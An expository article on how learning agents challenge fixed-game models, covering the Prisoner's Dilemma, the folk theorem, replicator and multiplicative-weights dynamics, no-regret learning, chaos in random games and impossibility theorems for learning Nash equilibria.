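# Fixed and changing games: how learning agents alter game-theoretic models of cooperation and competition

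## What a fixed game assumes and where learning agents break it

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which one player's best choice depends on what other players choose. A player can be a person, a firm, an animal or a computer program. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the theory its first general mathematical form in 1944, and John Nash extended it in 1950 with what is now called the Nash equilibrium. Economists and biologists have long used game theory to explain competition and cooperation. Computer scientists now apply it to AI systems that bid, trade and negotiate with one another.

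Many of game theory's best-known models are fixed games, also called static models, in which the players, their available actions and their payoffs stay the same whether the players meet once or a thousand times. A learning agent has a learning rule, a procedure for changing its strategy in response to experience. Learning agents don't fit these models well because each one changes the situation that every other agent faces as it learns. How much a fixed game can still predict about them depends on the model's assumptions, as one small example shows.

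### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. The matrix below lists their payoffs for each combination of actions, with the row player's payoff first.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The Prisoner's Dilemma gets its name from a story about two arrested suspects, each of whom can go free by confessing and implicating the other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Albert Tucker made up the story to explain the game to an audience of psychologists. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher had already tried the game out on two colleagues.

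If Column cooperates, Row earns 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If Column defects, Row earns 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Row earns more by defecting in both cases, so defection strictly dominates cooperation, and the same holds for Column. A mixed strategy, which picks among actions with set probabilities, does not help either. If Column cooperates with probability q, Row expects 3q from cooperating and 5q + (1 − q) = 1 + 4q from defecting. Defecting earns 1 + q more for every q, so giving cooperation any positive probability lowers Row's expected payoff.

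A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies from which no player gains by changing strategy alone. Mutual defection is the only one here, although both players would prefer the 3 each from mutual cooperation. Other games have several equilibria. In a game that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* calls Hi-lo, two players earn 10 each if both pick the first option, 1 each if both pick the second, and nothing if they fail to match. Both matching outcomes are Nash equilibria because a player who switches alone gets nothing, so we can't conclude from the definition alone that the players will reach the better one.

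Theorists also disagree about what an equilibrium is for. The older reading, borrowed from physics, treats it as a state of rest in which the forces inside a system balance. The encyclopedia's entry treats such equilibria as tools for analysis rather than predictions of what anyone will observe. Other theorists also require a solution to be the outcome that rational players would work out for themselves. Neither reading explains how players who start out of equilibrium would reach it.

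### What repetition adds

Flood and Dresher had their colleagues play the game 100 times in a row. In theory, players won't cooperate if they know which round is last. Both defect in round 100 because there is no later round to influence. Their choices in round 99 therefore can't affect what happens in round 100, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

The reasoning fails if the players never know which round is the last. A discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, then gives the weight of a payoff one round later relative to the same payoff now. Experimenters usually implement it as the probability that the game continues for another round, so δ = 0.75 means four rounds on average. Suppose both players adopt a simple plan: cooperate until somebody defects, then defect forever. A player who sticks to the plan earns

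3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ).

A player who defects now earns 5 once and 1 in every later round:

5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Sticking to the plan is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, which rearranges to

δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

The numerator is the one-off gain from defecting. At δ = 0.9, cooperation is worth 30 and defection 14. At δ = 0.3, cooperation is worth about 4.3 and defection about 5.4, so the plan fails because defection is worth more. The threat is also credible, since permanent mutual defection is an equilibrium and neither player gains by abandoning the punishment once it has begun. Game theorists call an equilibrium subgame perfect if its threats are credible at every point in the game.

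Under this threat, players can sustain cooperation in every round if δ is at least 0.5, but other patterns have their own thresholds. For example, the players could take turns being the only one to defect, with any deviation again punished by permanent defection. The player whose turn it is to earn 0 then expects 5δ/(1 − δ²) from continuing to take turns and 1/(1 − δ) from defecting instead, so the arrangement holds when δ is at least 0.25.

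The general result is known as the folk theorem. Each player has a minimum payoff, which is the lowest the others can hold them to when they respond as well as possible. In the Prisoner's Dilemma this is 1, since a player can always defect. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, proved that in a two-player game every achievable pair of average payoffs above these minimums can result from a subgame perfect equilibrium if the players are patient enough. With more players, the theorem needs a further condition that makes it possible to reward players who carry out a punishment.

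This allows a very wide range of outcomes. For example, both players could cooperate in six rounds out of ten, while in the other four Row defects and Column cooperates. Row then averages 3.8 and Column 1.8. Row exploits Column, but Column still gets more than the 1 that follows a breakdown, so sufficiently patient players can sustain the arrangement. Constant defection is also an equilibrium. Rasmusen (1992) showed that subgame perfection rules out almost no observable behaviour over any finite stretch of an infinitely repeated game.

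Repetition therefore explains how cooperation is possible, but not which equilibrium learners will reach. Experiments with people support this. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pooled 157,170 choices by 2,415 subjects from 15 papers. Most subjects played several repeated games in turn, each with a new partner or at least a fresh start. The paper estimated how first-round cooperation would change if the chance of another round rose from 0.105 to 0.895. In a subject's first repeated game, cooperation would rise from about 49% to 62%. By the fifteenth, the incentives were the same but subjects had learned, and cooperation would rise from about 20% to 81%.

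In an earlier set of experiments, *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2007) found that cooperation declined with experience where no equilibrium could support it, but did not always increase where one could. Their later survey found high rates of cooperation only where cooperating remained attractive despite real doubt about what the other player would do. So the equilibrium calculation reliably predicted where cooperation would fail, but not where it would succeed. The subjects were human, and software may learn differently, but the theory has the same gap for any learner.

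### Three meanings of "dynamic"

Critics often call game theory static and ask for something dynamic in its place. The word covers at least three different things.

A repeated game is still a fixed game. The payoff matrix stays the same and, in a sense, so do the strategies. A plan such as "cooperate until somebody defects" produces different actions after different histories, but the player chooses the whole plan at the outset and never revises it.

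Learning changes an agent's strategy. A trading program retrained every week on its rivals' recent behaviour may follow a different strategy each week, even if its payoff matrix stays the same all year. For its rivals, the same action can then lead to different results over time. Researchers call this non-stationarity, and here it arises because other agents are learning.

Finally, the game can change. The payoffs may shift, new actions may become available, or the players may face a different situation. For example, if two fishing fleets catch too much this year, their payoffs will be smaller next year whatever strategies they then adopt.

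Classical game theory already has models of repeated play, learning and changing games. The folk theorem is a result about repeated games. For learning, İşeri and Bayraktar (2026), in *The Learning Approach to Games*, trace the literature back to George Brown's fictitious play, in which each player tracks how often opponents have used each action and responds as well as possible to those frequencies. For games that change, Lloyd Shapley defined stochastic games in 1953, in which the players' actions move them between states. Wang, Fu and Chen (2024), in *Mathematics of multi-agent learning systems at the interface of game theory*, propose combining such tools with machine learning and point out that learning agents may not end up at a Nash equilibrium.

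The dispute is therefore about which model fits which case. A repeated fixed game describes two bidding programs with frozen strategies well. If their owners keep retraining them, the analyst also needs a learning rule for each program. If aggressive bidding drives other firms out of the market, the model must also explain the payoffs.

### Four assumptions that learning can break

An analyst who predicts behaviour from the equilibrium of a fixed payoff matrix must first assume that play settles there. At a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy alone, but play may never come near that point. İşeri and Bayraktar illustrate the problem with a rock-paper-scissors tournament in which a player faces ten opponents. The equilibrium is to choose each action with probability one third. Uniform play can't be exploited, but it doesn't exploit anyone either, so a player who wants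 to win will look for patterns in the others' play and try to hide or fake patterns of their own. The equilibrium still holds in this example, because if all eleven players randomised uniformly, none could improve their chances by doing anything else. But it is of little use as advice or a forecast once the others play differently. İşeri and Bayraktar accept the traditional framework for designing good policies in well-defined environments, but object that it leaves out how the players work.

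The analyst also assumes that payoffs stay fixed while the players learn. Even a small change in payoffs can make cooperation unsustainable. Suppose that past defections have damaged a shared asset, so that mutual cooperation now pays 2 each instead of 3, while the other payoffs are unchanged. The threshold for sustained cooperation rises from 0.5 to (5 − 2)/(5 − 1) = 0.75. Two players with δ = 0.6 could have sustained cooperation before the damage but cannot do so with the same threat afterwards, though neither has become less patient.

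In a fixed game, only payoffs are supposed to matter. The numbers in the matrix should include everything a player cares about, so two situations with the same numbers are the same game, however anyone describes them. For people this is sometimes a fair approximation. In their pooled data, Dal Bó and Fréchette found that multiplying all payoffs by a constant, or adding a constant to them, had no significant effect on cooperation. They also cite a 2013 experiment by Kagel and Schley in which stating payoffs in cents instead of dollars made no difference. But these results concern the scale of the numbers. A language model receives the entire game as text, including a story and labels for the actions, and its choices may depend on more than the numbers.

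The last assumption is that players do not try to influence how their opponents learn. In a Nash equilibrium, each player takes the others' strategies as given. Against a learner, an action affects both today's payoff and what the opponent learns. The threat in the repeated game works on an opponent who already knows the plan and can calculate its consequences, whereas a learner has to discover them by trial and error. Wang and colleagues give an example in a repeated donation game, a simplified Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player can give up some payoff to provide the other with a larger benefit. One player begins with an extortionate strategy and adjusts it to earn more. Because the other keeps to a strategy that does not give in to extortion, these adjustments lead the first player towards fair or cooperative play. When both players adapt at similar speeds, they can end up in an arms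 race in which neither secures a lasting gain.

### The case against training on a world that does not respond

In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) use these concerns to criticize how developers build AI. Their position paper, for the International Conference on Machine Learning, describes a pipeline that trains a model on a fixed body of text, refines it against a frozen model of human approval and scores it on fixed tests. None of these responds strategically to the system. The paper calls this approach solipsistic because it treats other agents as part of a fixed environment.

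The formal starting point is the Markov decision process, the standard model of a single agent acting over time. In it, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of moving to state s′ after action a in state s, and R(s, a) is the reward. Neither depends on the agent's policy π, its rule for choosing actions. Once developers deploy the policy, people, institutions and other programs observe it and adapt. The agent then faces probabilities Pπ and rewards Rπ. If either differs from the original because of those adaptations, the problem has *endogenous non-stationarity*. Seasonal change and other drift that would have occurred without the agent do not count.

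The "train-test-deploy gap" measures the consequence:

Gap(π) = J_train(π) − J_deploy(π),

where J_train is the policy's expected discounted reward under the historical data and J_deploy is the same quantity once others have responded. The standard Prisoner's Dilemma is enough for an illustration. Suppose that in the historical data opponents cooperated 80% of the time. Defecting appears to earn 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 1 = 4.2 a round and cooperating 0.8 × 3 = 2.4, so training favours defection. After deployment the opponents notice and defect as well. The agent earns 1, and the gap is 3.2. Had it cooperated and the opponents reciprocated fully, it would have earned 3 against a forecast of 2.4, a gap of −0.6. Adaptation can help an agent as well as hurt it.

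Trivedi and colleagues are mostly concerned with the harmful case. They call a family of policies self-undermining when a change that improves performance in training worsens it in deployment. They sketch a proof that this happens when others respond optimally and smoothly to the policy, and their responses reduce the agent's payoff by more than the change directly increases it. The proof is a straightforward application of the chain rule. It does not show whether these conditions hold in a particular market or workplace, which is an empirical question.

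The payoff matrix in the illustration stayed the same while the opponents' strategies changed, so a game theorist would describe the whole episode as learning in a fixed game. Trivedi and colleagues accept much of this. They note that the underlying laws of the environment may stay constant, and they propose the stochastic game as the proper model. That part of their argument criticizes single-agent training and uses game theory to correct it. But they also argue that a powerful new agent can change which strategies are available and what others can observe, which changes the game itself.

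Trivedi and colleagues' central claim concerns cooperation, which they define as the process by which a society steers towards good equilibria and away from bad ones. This process may include competition between individuals, whereas in the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperation is an action. They define equilibrium selection risk as the welfare lost when a deployment tips a system from one equilibrium to another. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with δ above 0.5, a slide from sustained cooperation to constant defection cuts the players' combined payoff from 6 a round to 2. This can happen even when each player follows its own objective perfectly throughout. The folk theorem supports the premise that good and bad equilibria coexist, but it gives no reason to think that an agent trained in isolation will favour the bad ones.

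Trivedi and colleagues doubt that a more capable system could simply predict how others will adapt. They argue that large deployments create situations with no precedent in the data, and that people who expect a prediction may change their behaviour because of it. An agent that models others who are modelling it also faces a regress, and wherever it cuts the regress off, it is again treating somebody as fixed. They also object on political grounds that even a perfect forecast would not give a system the right to settle matters that affected people are entitled to contest. The other objections are good reasons to expect prediction to be difficult, but they do not show that a system with imperfect predictions must do badly, since people manage with imperfect predictions of one another all the time.

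The paper makes an argument and reports no new experiments. It opens with an invented scene in which rival reservation programs fill San Francisco's restaurants with phantom bookings. Its evidence comes from other researchers and varies in how directly it bears on the thesis. The most directly relevant is work on algorithms that adapt to one another, such as pricing programs that learn to set prices above competitive levels. The paper also cites the 2010 Flash Crash, in which automated trading contributed to a sudden market collapse, and studies linking engagement-driven recommendation to polarisation.

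Other examples show only that people change. Habitual users of satellite navigation form weaker mental maps, and writers offered automatic suggestions use less varied language. Trivedi and colleagues call such cases the empirical signature of self-undermining, but their definition requires a system's performance to fall in deployment as its training performance rises. They report no such measurement for navigation or writing tools, and a navigation system may well become more valuable to its owner as its users get worse at navigating.

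They also discuss a contrary result from Filippo Tonini and Lukas Galke, who found that competition between groups led language-model agents to cooperate. They respond that the agents played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with identifiable partners and unchanging rules, and that classical theory already allows for cooperation under those conditions.

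## Why learning in a fixed game may never reach equilibrium

Players who learn from experience may never settle at a game's Nash equilibrium, even if the payoffs never change. In some games they converge to it, but in others they may circle it, drift away from it or follow a path too irregular to predict. The outcome depends on both the payoffs and the learning rule, and in the simplest cases it can be worked out with a little algebra.

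### Replicator dynamics and multiplicative weights

One standard model of adaptation comes from evolutionary biology. Suppose that strategy i makes up a share xᵢ of a population. In replicator dynamics, a strategy's share grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the average:

xᵢ′ = xᵢ(uᵢ − ū).

Here xᵢ′ is the rate at which the share changes, uᵢ is the strategy's current expected payoff and ū is the average payoff in the population. If a strategy has a 20% share and earns 3 while the average is 2, its share grows at a rate of 0.2 × (3 − 2) = 0.2 per unit of time. The same equation describes a single learner if xᵢ is its probability of choosing action i.

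Computer programs learn in separate steps. Under a rule called multiplicative weights, a learner multiplies the probability of each action by exp(ηuᵢ), then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

xᵢ(t+1) = xᵢ(t) exp(ηuᵢ) / Σₖ xₖ(t) exp(ηuₖ).

When the step size η is small, exp(ηuᵢ) is close to 1 + ηuᵢ, and xᵢ changes by about ηxᵢ(uᵢ − ū) in one step. This is η times the rate of change in the replicator equation, so multiplicative weights approaches replicator dynamics as η shrinks towards zero. Boone and Piliouras (2019) use this connection in *From Darwin to Poincaré and von Neumann* to bring evolutionary biology and computer science into one framework.

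### Circling the equilibrium in Matching Pennies

In Matching Pennies, two players, Row and Column, each choose heads or tails. Row wins 1 from Column if the choices match and loses 1 to Column if they differ. The only Nash equilibrium is for both to choose heads with probability one half.

Let x be Row's probability of heads and y be Column's. Row expects y − (1 − y) = 2y − 1 from heads and 1 − 2y from tails, so heads earns 4y − 2 more. For Column, heads earns 4x − 2 less than tails. With two actions, the replicator equation reduces to x(1 − x) times the difference between their payoffs, which gives

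x′ = x(1 − x)(4y − 2)

y′ = −y(1 − y)(4x − 2).

Suppose Row starts out favouring heads. Column shifts towards tails to avoid a match, Row follows towards tails, Column moves back towards heads, and Row follows again. To see whether this chase closes in on the equilibrium, take the quantity H = x(1 − x)y(1 − y). The rate of change of its logarithm is

(1 − 2x)x′/[x(1 − x)] + (1 − 2y)y′/[y(1 − y)]

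= (1 − 2x)(4y − 2) − (1 − 2y)(4x − 2) = 0.

The last two terms cancel because both equal −2(2x − 1)(2y − 1), so H never changes. Its largest value is 1/16, at the equilibrium, and it falls to zero at the edges, where a player uses only one action. Each value in between gives a closed curve around the equilibrium. The players travel around the curve they started on for ever and never converge to the equilibrium.

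The players' average behaviour does match the equilibrium. The logarithm of Row's odds, ln[x/(1 − x)], changes at the rate x′/[x(1 − x)] = 4y − 2. After one full circuit x returns to its starting value, so these changes must sum to zero, which requires y to average one half. The same argument shows that x averages one half. Long-run frequencies therefore can't show whether the players have settled at the equilibrium, and here they spend almost all their time away from it.

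Boone and Piliouras show that this is typical of zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. If such a game has an equilibrium that uses every action, replicator dynamics keep a measure of distance from that equilibrium constant (in Matching Pennies, this measure depends only on H). Almost every path then returns infinitely often to points arbitrarily close to where it started. If no equilibrium uses every action, the actions that appear in no equilibrium die out.

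### Why separate steps drift outwards

A learner that moves in steps does worse. Start at x = 0.6 and y = 0.5 with a step size of 0.5. Column expects −0.2 from heads and 0.2 from tails, so its new probability of heads is

exp(−0.1)/[exp(−0.1) + exp(0.1)] ≈ 0.450.

Row is indifferent at first because y is one half, so x stays at 0.6. Repeating the calculation gives the following path.

| Step | x | y | H |
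|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.500 | 0.0600 |
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.450 | 0.0594 |
| 2 | 0.576 | 0.401 | 0.0587 |
| 3 | 0.527 | 0.365 | 0.0578 |
| 4 | 0.460 | 0.353 | 0.0567 |
| 7 | 0.297 | 0.510 | 0.0522 |
| 10 | 0.444 | 0.759 | 0.0452 |
| 14 | 0.845 | 0.530 | 0.0326 |

By step 14 the players have gone almost once around the equilibrium. Row chose heads 60% of the time at the start and now chooses it about 85% of the time. A Column player who noticed this and always chose tails would win about 0.69 a round on average. If Row played the equilibrium strategy, no choice would earn Column more than zero on average.

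On a graph of the two players' log odds, each value of H still marks out a closed curve that bends around the equilibrium. Replicator dynamics follow this curve continuously, but a multiplicative-weights step moves along its tangent and lands outside it, which causes the drift. Smaller steps slow the drift, but it occurs for every positive step size.

Gradient ascent, which repeatedly nudges each player's probabilities in the direction that most increases that player's payoff, has the same problem as multiplicative weights. *Agentic Markets* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2025), a survey of learning algorithms in markets, plots an example in Matching Pennies, where play that starts near the equilibrium spirals away from it even with a step size of 0.05.

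### What no-regret learning guarantees

Computer scientists usually judge a learning rule by its regret, which is how much more the agent would have earned with the best single action in hindsight. If uₜ(a) is the payoff that action a would have earned in round t, and aₜ is the action the agent took, regret after T rounds is

R(T) = maxₐ Σₜ uₜ(a) − Σₜ uₜ(aₜ).

Suppose Column chose heads in 60 of 100 rounds of Matching Pennies, and Row won 45 rounds and lost 55. Row earned −10 but would have earned 20 by choosing heads every time, so its regret is 30, or 0.3 a round. A no-regret rule drives average regret, R(T)/T, to zero or below, whatever the opponents do. Multiplicative weights achieves this if its step size shrinks at a suitable rate.

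When every player uses a no-regret rule, the record of their joint play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, a distribution over joint actions from which no player gains by committing in advance to one fixed action. This happens because a player's average regret is the gap between what the best fixed action would have earned over the recorded rounds and what the player actually earned. As that gap shrinks toward zero, the advantage of switching to any fixed action disappears. In two-player zero-sum games, this also brings each player's average strategy toward a Nash equilibrium.

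In other games the guarantee can be very weak. Bichler and colleagues warn that a coarse correlated equilibrium may include dominated strategies, and it can even consist entirely of them. Suppose two players each choose left or right and earn 1 if they match. Each can also take a bonus of 0.1, whatever the other does. Refusing the bonus is strictly dominated, because making the same choice of side and taking the bonus always earns 0.1 more. Now suppose both players always refuse it, and choose left together in half the rounds and right together in the other half. Each earns 1 a round. A player who instead always chose the same side and took the bonus would match only half the time, earning 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6 on average. Neither player can gain by switching to a fixed action, so this is a coarse correlated equilibrium, even though both players use only strictly dominated strategies.

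Actual learners need not end up there. Under multiplicative weights with a step size of 0.5, the probability of "left without bonus" relative to "left with bonus" shrinks by a factor of exp(0.05) each step, or about 148 over 100 steps. The example shows only that low regret does not by itself rule out foolish play.

Regret is also calculated as if the opponent would have acted the same way whatever the agent did. Suppose the threat of permanent defection keeps two players cooperating for 100 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each earns 300. Constant defection against the same record of cooperation would have earned 500, so each player has a regret of 200, even though in reality the first defection would have ended the cooperation. Mutual defection is the only coarse correlated equilibrium of the single-round game, because defection earns more against any fixed action. Two no-regret learners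 will therefore abandon cooperation even if, by the folk theorem, patient players could sustain it.

### Cycles and chaos in random games

Matching Pennies might be an unusual case. Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, studied how common such behaviour is by generating games at random. They gave each of two players 50 actions, drew the payoffs from a normal distribution and then held them fixed. A parameter Γ set the correlation between the two players' payoffs. At Γ = −1 the game is zero-sum, and at Γ = 0 the payoffs are unrelated.

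Each player keeps a score Qᵢ for every action and turns the scores into probabilities:

Qᵢ(t+1) = (1 − α)Qᵢ(t) + uᵢ(t)

xᵢ(t) = exp(βQᵢ(t)) / Σₖ exp(βQₖ(t)).

Here uᵢ(t) is the action's expected payoff against the opponent's current mixed strategy. The parameter α is the rate of memory loss. At α = 0 every past payoff counts equally, and at α = 1 only the latest one counts. β measures sensitivity to payoffs. At β = 0 the player chooses at random, while at large β even a small payoff advantage leads the player to choose an action almost every time. With α = 0, the rule is multiplicative weights with step size β. Economists have fitted more general versions of the rule to people's choices in experiments, and Galla and Farmer consider their settings roughly realistic.

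In simulations with β = 0.01, strategies usually settled at a fixed point when memories were short and the game was close to zero-sum. When memories were long and payoffs were nearly uncorrelated, strategies usually either repeated in a loop, called a limit cycle, or became chaotic, meaning that tiny differences in the starting strategies grew until long-range forecasts were useless. Galla and Farmer say they do not know why the most complicated chaos appeared with very long memories and Γ around −0.6. In one chaotic run, some actions had probabilities as low as 10⁻⁷² for long periods before suddenly becoming likely again. When memories were long and payoffs were positively correlated, there were many fixed points, and the starting strategies affected which one the players reached.

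A fixed point of this rule is not necessarily a Nash equilibrium. Memory loss keeps the scores from growing without limit, so each player keeps some probability of choosing an action other than its best one. In the same Prisoner's Dilemma as before, if both players cooperate with probability p, the score for defecting settles at (1 + p)/α above the score for cooperating. When α equals β, a fixed point therefore requires p = 1/[1 + exp(1 + p)], or about 0.23. Play settles down, but each player still cooperates in almost a quarter of rounds even though defection is dominant. Random exploration can similarly steady play while keeping it away from the Nash equilibrium.

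Pangallo, Sanders and colleagues (2017), in *A taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 × 2 games*, found the same effect when they studied every type of game with two players and two actions. With heavy memory loss or weak incentives, players drift towards random choice, possibly far from any equilibrium. When players respond quickly to payoffs, the structure of the game matters more. Play converges close to the equilibrium in games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, and to one of several equilibria in games where the players want to coordinate. Games like Matching Pennies produce cycles and sometimes chaos, because each player's best response keeps prompting the other to change.

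Pangallo and colleagues take seriously the objection that a clever player would notice a cycle and exploit it, making it disappear. They reply that forecasting takes effort, and that several players trying to outguess one another can themselves produce complex behaviour. Galla and Farmer add that forecasting from past data works only if the pattern is simple enough. They conjecture that some games are unlearnable, meaning that any learning rule would end in high-dimensional chaos. Because they simulated only one family of rules, their results make the conjecture plausible but do not test it.

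More players make convergence harder. In *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, Sanders, Galla and Farmer (2016) extended the analysis beyond two players. They used methods from statistical physics to estimate which combinations of memory loss and payoff sensitivity lead to a single stable fixed point when each player has very many actions. The range of such combinations shrinks towards nothing as the number of players grows. In zero-sum games with two players, chaos appeared only as memory loss became negligible relative to payoff sensitivity, but with three or more players it appeared over a range of ratios between the two. The researchers could check only small games by simulation, because a game with ten players and ten actions each already requires 100 billion random payoffs.

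These findings describe what is typical of games whose payoffs are drawn at random from a normal distribution. In the games where companies deploy software, the payoffs have patterns that such a draw would almost never produce, because they depend on things like the rules of an auction or the way traffic slows as a road fills up. Some of those patterns make learning much easier.

### Can any learning rule reach equilibrium in every game?

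The failures described so far belong to particular rules, so a better rule might avoid them. However, in a 2003 theorem cited by Bichler and colleagues, Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell proved that in some games no uncoupled rule leads to a Nash equilibrium. Under an uncoupled rule, a player may respond to its own payoffs and to others' actions but does not use others' payoffs. This restriction is realistic for markets, where a bidding program rarely knows its rivals' costs, and multiplicative weights satisfies it. The theorem does not cover rules that experiment at random, and Hart and Mas-Colell later found one that almost certainly brings play to an approximate equilibrium.

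In *Nash, Conley, and Computation*, Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022) allowed learning rules to use every player's payoffs. They required each rule to be continuous, deterministic and memoryless, so that in a given game the players' current mixed strategies alone determine how those strategies change next. They found a variant of rock-paper-scissors, with three actions per player, in which no such rule converges to the set of Nash equilibria under their definition of convergence.

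Their proof compares the shapes of two sets. The possible combinations of mixed strategies in this game fill a solid four-dimensional region with no holes, and the equilibria form a closed loop inside it. If the loop as a whole attracted play from everywhere, the rule would continuously gather a region without a hole into a loop that has one. This is impossible, much as a rubber disc can't be pulled onto its own rim without tearing. Any rule that makes the loop attract nearby play must therefore leave some starting points from which play never reaches it.

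The loop exists because the game is degenerate. In a degenerate two-player game, numerical coincidences among the payoffs give some mixed strategy more best responses than actions it mixes. Almost any small change to the payoffs removes the coincidences and leaves a finite number of separate equilibria. For games without such coincidences, Milionis and colleagues describe a simple rule that always works, which is to choose one equilibrium in advance and move straight towards it, slowing down as the players' possible gains shrink. But somebody has to find that equilibrium before the players can start learning.

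They also considered approximate equilibria, in which no player can gain more than a small amount ε by switching. With payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the approximate equilibria of their game still form a thickened loop for ε up to about 0.09, so the same argument applies. It also applies to nearby games without the coincidences. But the result depends on a strict test: the rule's long-run states (formally, its chain recurrent points) must include all the approximate equilibria and no other states. A rule that always takes the players straight to one exact equilibrium fails this test.

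In *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), two of whom helped prove the theorem, point out that the proof needs both a degenerate game and a strong definition of convergence. If convergence only requires every path to end at some equilibrium, suitable learning rules do exist. They argue that the real obstacle is the computation each step requires, and ask whether a rule that always converges can also be "locally tractable", meaning that the time to compute a step grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the game.

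The rule that moves straight towards a chosen equilibrium almost certainly cannot be computed quickly. A single step reveals the direction of the equilibrium, which must therefore lie on a known line, and Biggar and colleagues provide a fast method for finding any equilibrium on a given line. Anyone who could compute the step quickly could therefore find equilibria quickly in general. Computer scientists call the class of problems reducible to finding a Nash equilibrium PPAD, and most doubt that fast algorithms exist for all of them. The paper also constructs a more elaborate family of rules that divides the strategy space among several equilibria, and shows that a tractable version would allow randomised algorithms to quickly solve every problem in the class NP, which is also unlikely.

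A broader theorem covers rules that have a measure of progress, a quantity that moves in one direction at every step until play reaches equilibrium. If both the rule and the measure were easy to compute, PPAD would equal a smaller class called CLS, which researchers also think unlikely. The general claim remains a conjecture. A rule with easy steps might need exponentially many of them, so it would not necessarily give a fast way to find equilibria. Biggar and colleagues also show that the usual style of proof, which treats the rule as a black box and uses only its outputs, is unlikely to settle the conjecture.

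All these theorems concern learning rules meant to work in every game. They are a serious problem for anyone who defends the Nash equilibrium by saying that players will eventually reach it in any game. They do not show that learning fails in a particular auction or market, where a rule has to work for only one kind of payoff matrix.

### Games in which learning does converge

The Prisoner's Dilemma is an easy case, in which a fixed model predicts replicator dynamics and gradient ascent very well. If the players cooperate with probabilities p and q, replicator dynamics give p′ = −p(1 − p)(1 + q), which is negative whenever p lies strictly between 0 and 1, so cooperation declines from every such starting point. For gradient ascent with the same payoffs as above, Bichler and colleagues prove that play always converges to mutual defection if the steps are small enough.

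Mutual defection is a strict equilibrium, so a player who switches alone does worse. Bichler and colleagues report a 2021 result by Angeliki Giannou and others that, for a broad family of no-regret rules, an equilibrium is stable and attracts nearby play if and only if it is strict. This explains why learning does not settle in Matching Pennies, whose only equilibrium is mixed. At a mixed equilibrium, every action a player uses earns the same, so the player has no incentive to return after a small departure.

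Learning is guaranteed to converge to a strict equilibrium only if it starts nearby. If two people prefer different evenings out but would rather go together than apart, both joint outings are strict equilibria, and the one they reach depends on where they start. Even when a game has only one strict equilibrium, learning may not reach it from every starting point. Bichler and colleagues construct a version of Matching Pennies with a third action that pays well if both players choose it. A player who tries it alone loses more than one penny, so players who start with the original two actions can keep cycling between them and never reach the better outcome.

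How a designer represents the choices can also matter. Bichler and colleagues give an example in which two firms each choose how much to sell, from 0 to 1, and a larger total lowers the price. If the firms can choose any quantity in that range, the only equilibrium is for each to sell 2/3, and gradient learning with suitable step sizes converges to it. If they can choose only multiples of 1/7, there are three neighbouring equilibria, none of them strict. The usual proofs of convergence then no longer apply, although learning may still bring the firms' choices close to these three equilibria.

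Potential games are a larger class in which learning tends to reach equilibrium. In these games a single function, the potential, rises whenever a player changes its strategy to its own benefit. Suppose two delivery companies each send a van down one of two roads, and a road takes 10 minutes with one van on it but 20 with two. If both use the same road, either saves 10 minutes by switching, and then neither gains by moving again. Because every improvement raises the potential, a sequence of improvements can never return to its start. In Matching Pennies, four such switches lead back to the start, so the game has no potential. Boone and Piliouras note that replicator dynamics converge to Nash equilibria in potential games, typically ones in which no player randomises. Convergence still depends on the step size. Milionis and colleagues cite work by Palaiopanos, Panageas and Piliouras showing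 that multiplicative weights with a fixed step size can cycle or become chaotic in congestion games, which are potential games.

For zero-sum games, researchers have changed the learning rule instead. An optimistic method uses the latest change in payoffs as a forecast of the next one. In multiplicative weights, this means replacing the current payoff uᵢ(t) with 2uᵢ(t) − uᵢ(t − 1). Row then responds to how Column's strategy is changing as well as to the strategy itself, which counteracts the outward drift. If Matching Pennies starts again from x = 0.6 and y = 0.5, with a step size of 0.5 and no change in payoffs before the first step, the players reach about x = 0.493 and y = 0.505 after 14 steps. The ordinary rule had taken them to 0.845 and 0.530.

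Milionis and colleagues list several optimistic methods whose actual play, not just its average, provably converges to equilibrium in zero-sum games. The proofs assume that the payoff matrix stays fixed and that all players use the prescribed method. A company can choose its own algorithm but not its rivals', and most commercial situations are not zero-sum, so these methods solve the convergence problem mainly where one designer controls all the learners.

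Bichler and colleagues nevertheless defend starting with fixed games. Their example is two luxury car sellers who serve thousands of customers a day and so face much the same game repeatedly. They argue that if wasteful price cycles appear even in this simple setting, cycles can also appear when supply and demand change. This inference is sound, since a market that stays constant is one case of a market that might change. They also suggest that if algorithms reach an efficient equilibrium in the fixed model, cycles and collusion may be less of a worry in practice. This argument is weaker, because a learning rule that converges when payoffs are fixed may not keep up when they change.

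## Predicting cycles and sets of outcomes instead of one point

If learners often fail to reach a Nash equilibrium, an analyst can try to predict where they will end up instead. In 2019 Christos Papadimitriou and Georgios Piliouras proposed treating the long-run outcomes of learning as the meaning of a game, whether those outcomes are equilibria, cycles or something more complicated. The prediction is then a set of strategy combinations that play approaches and does not leave.

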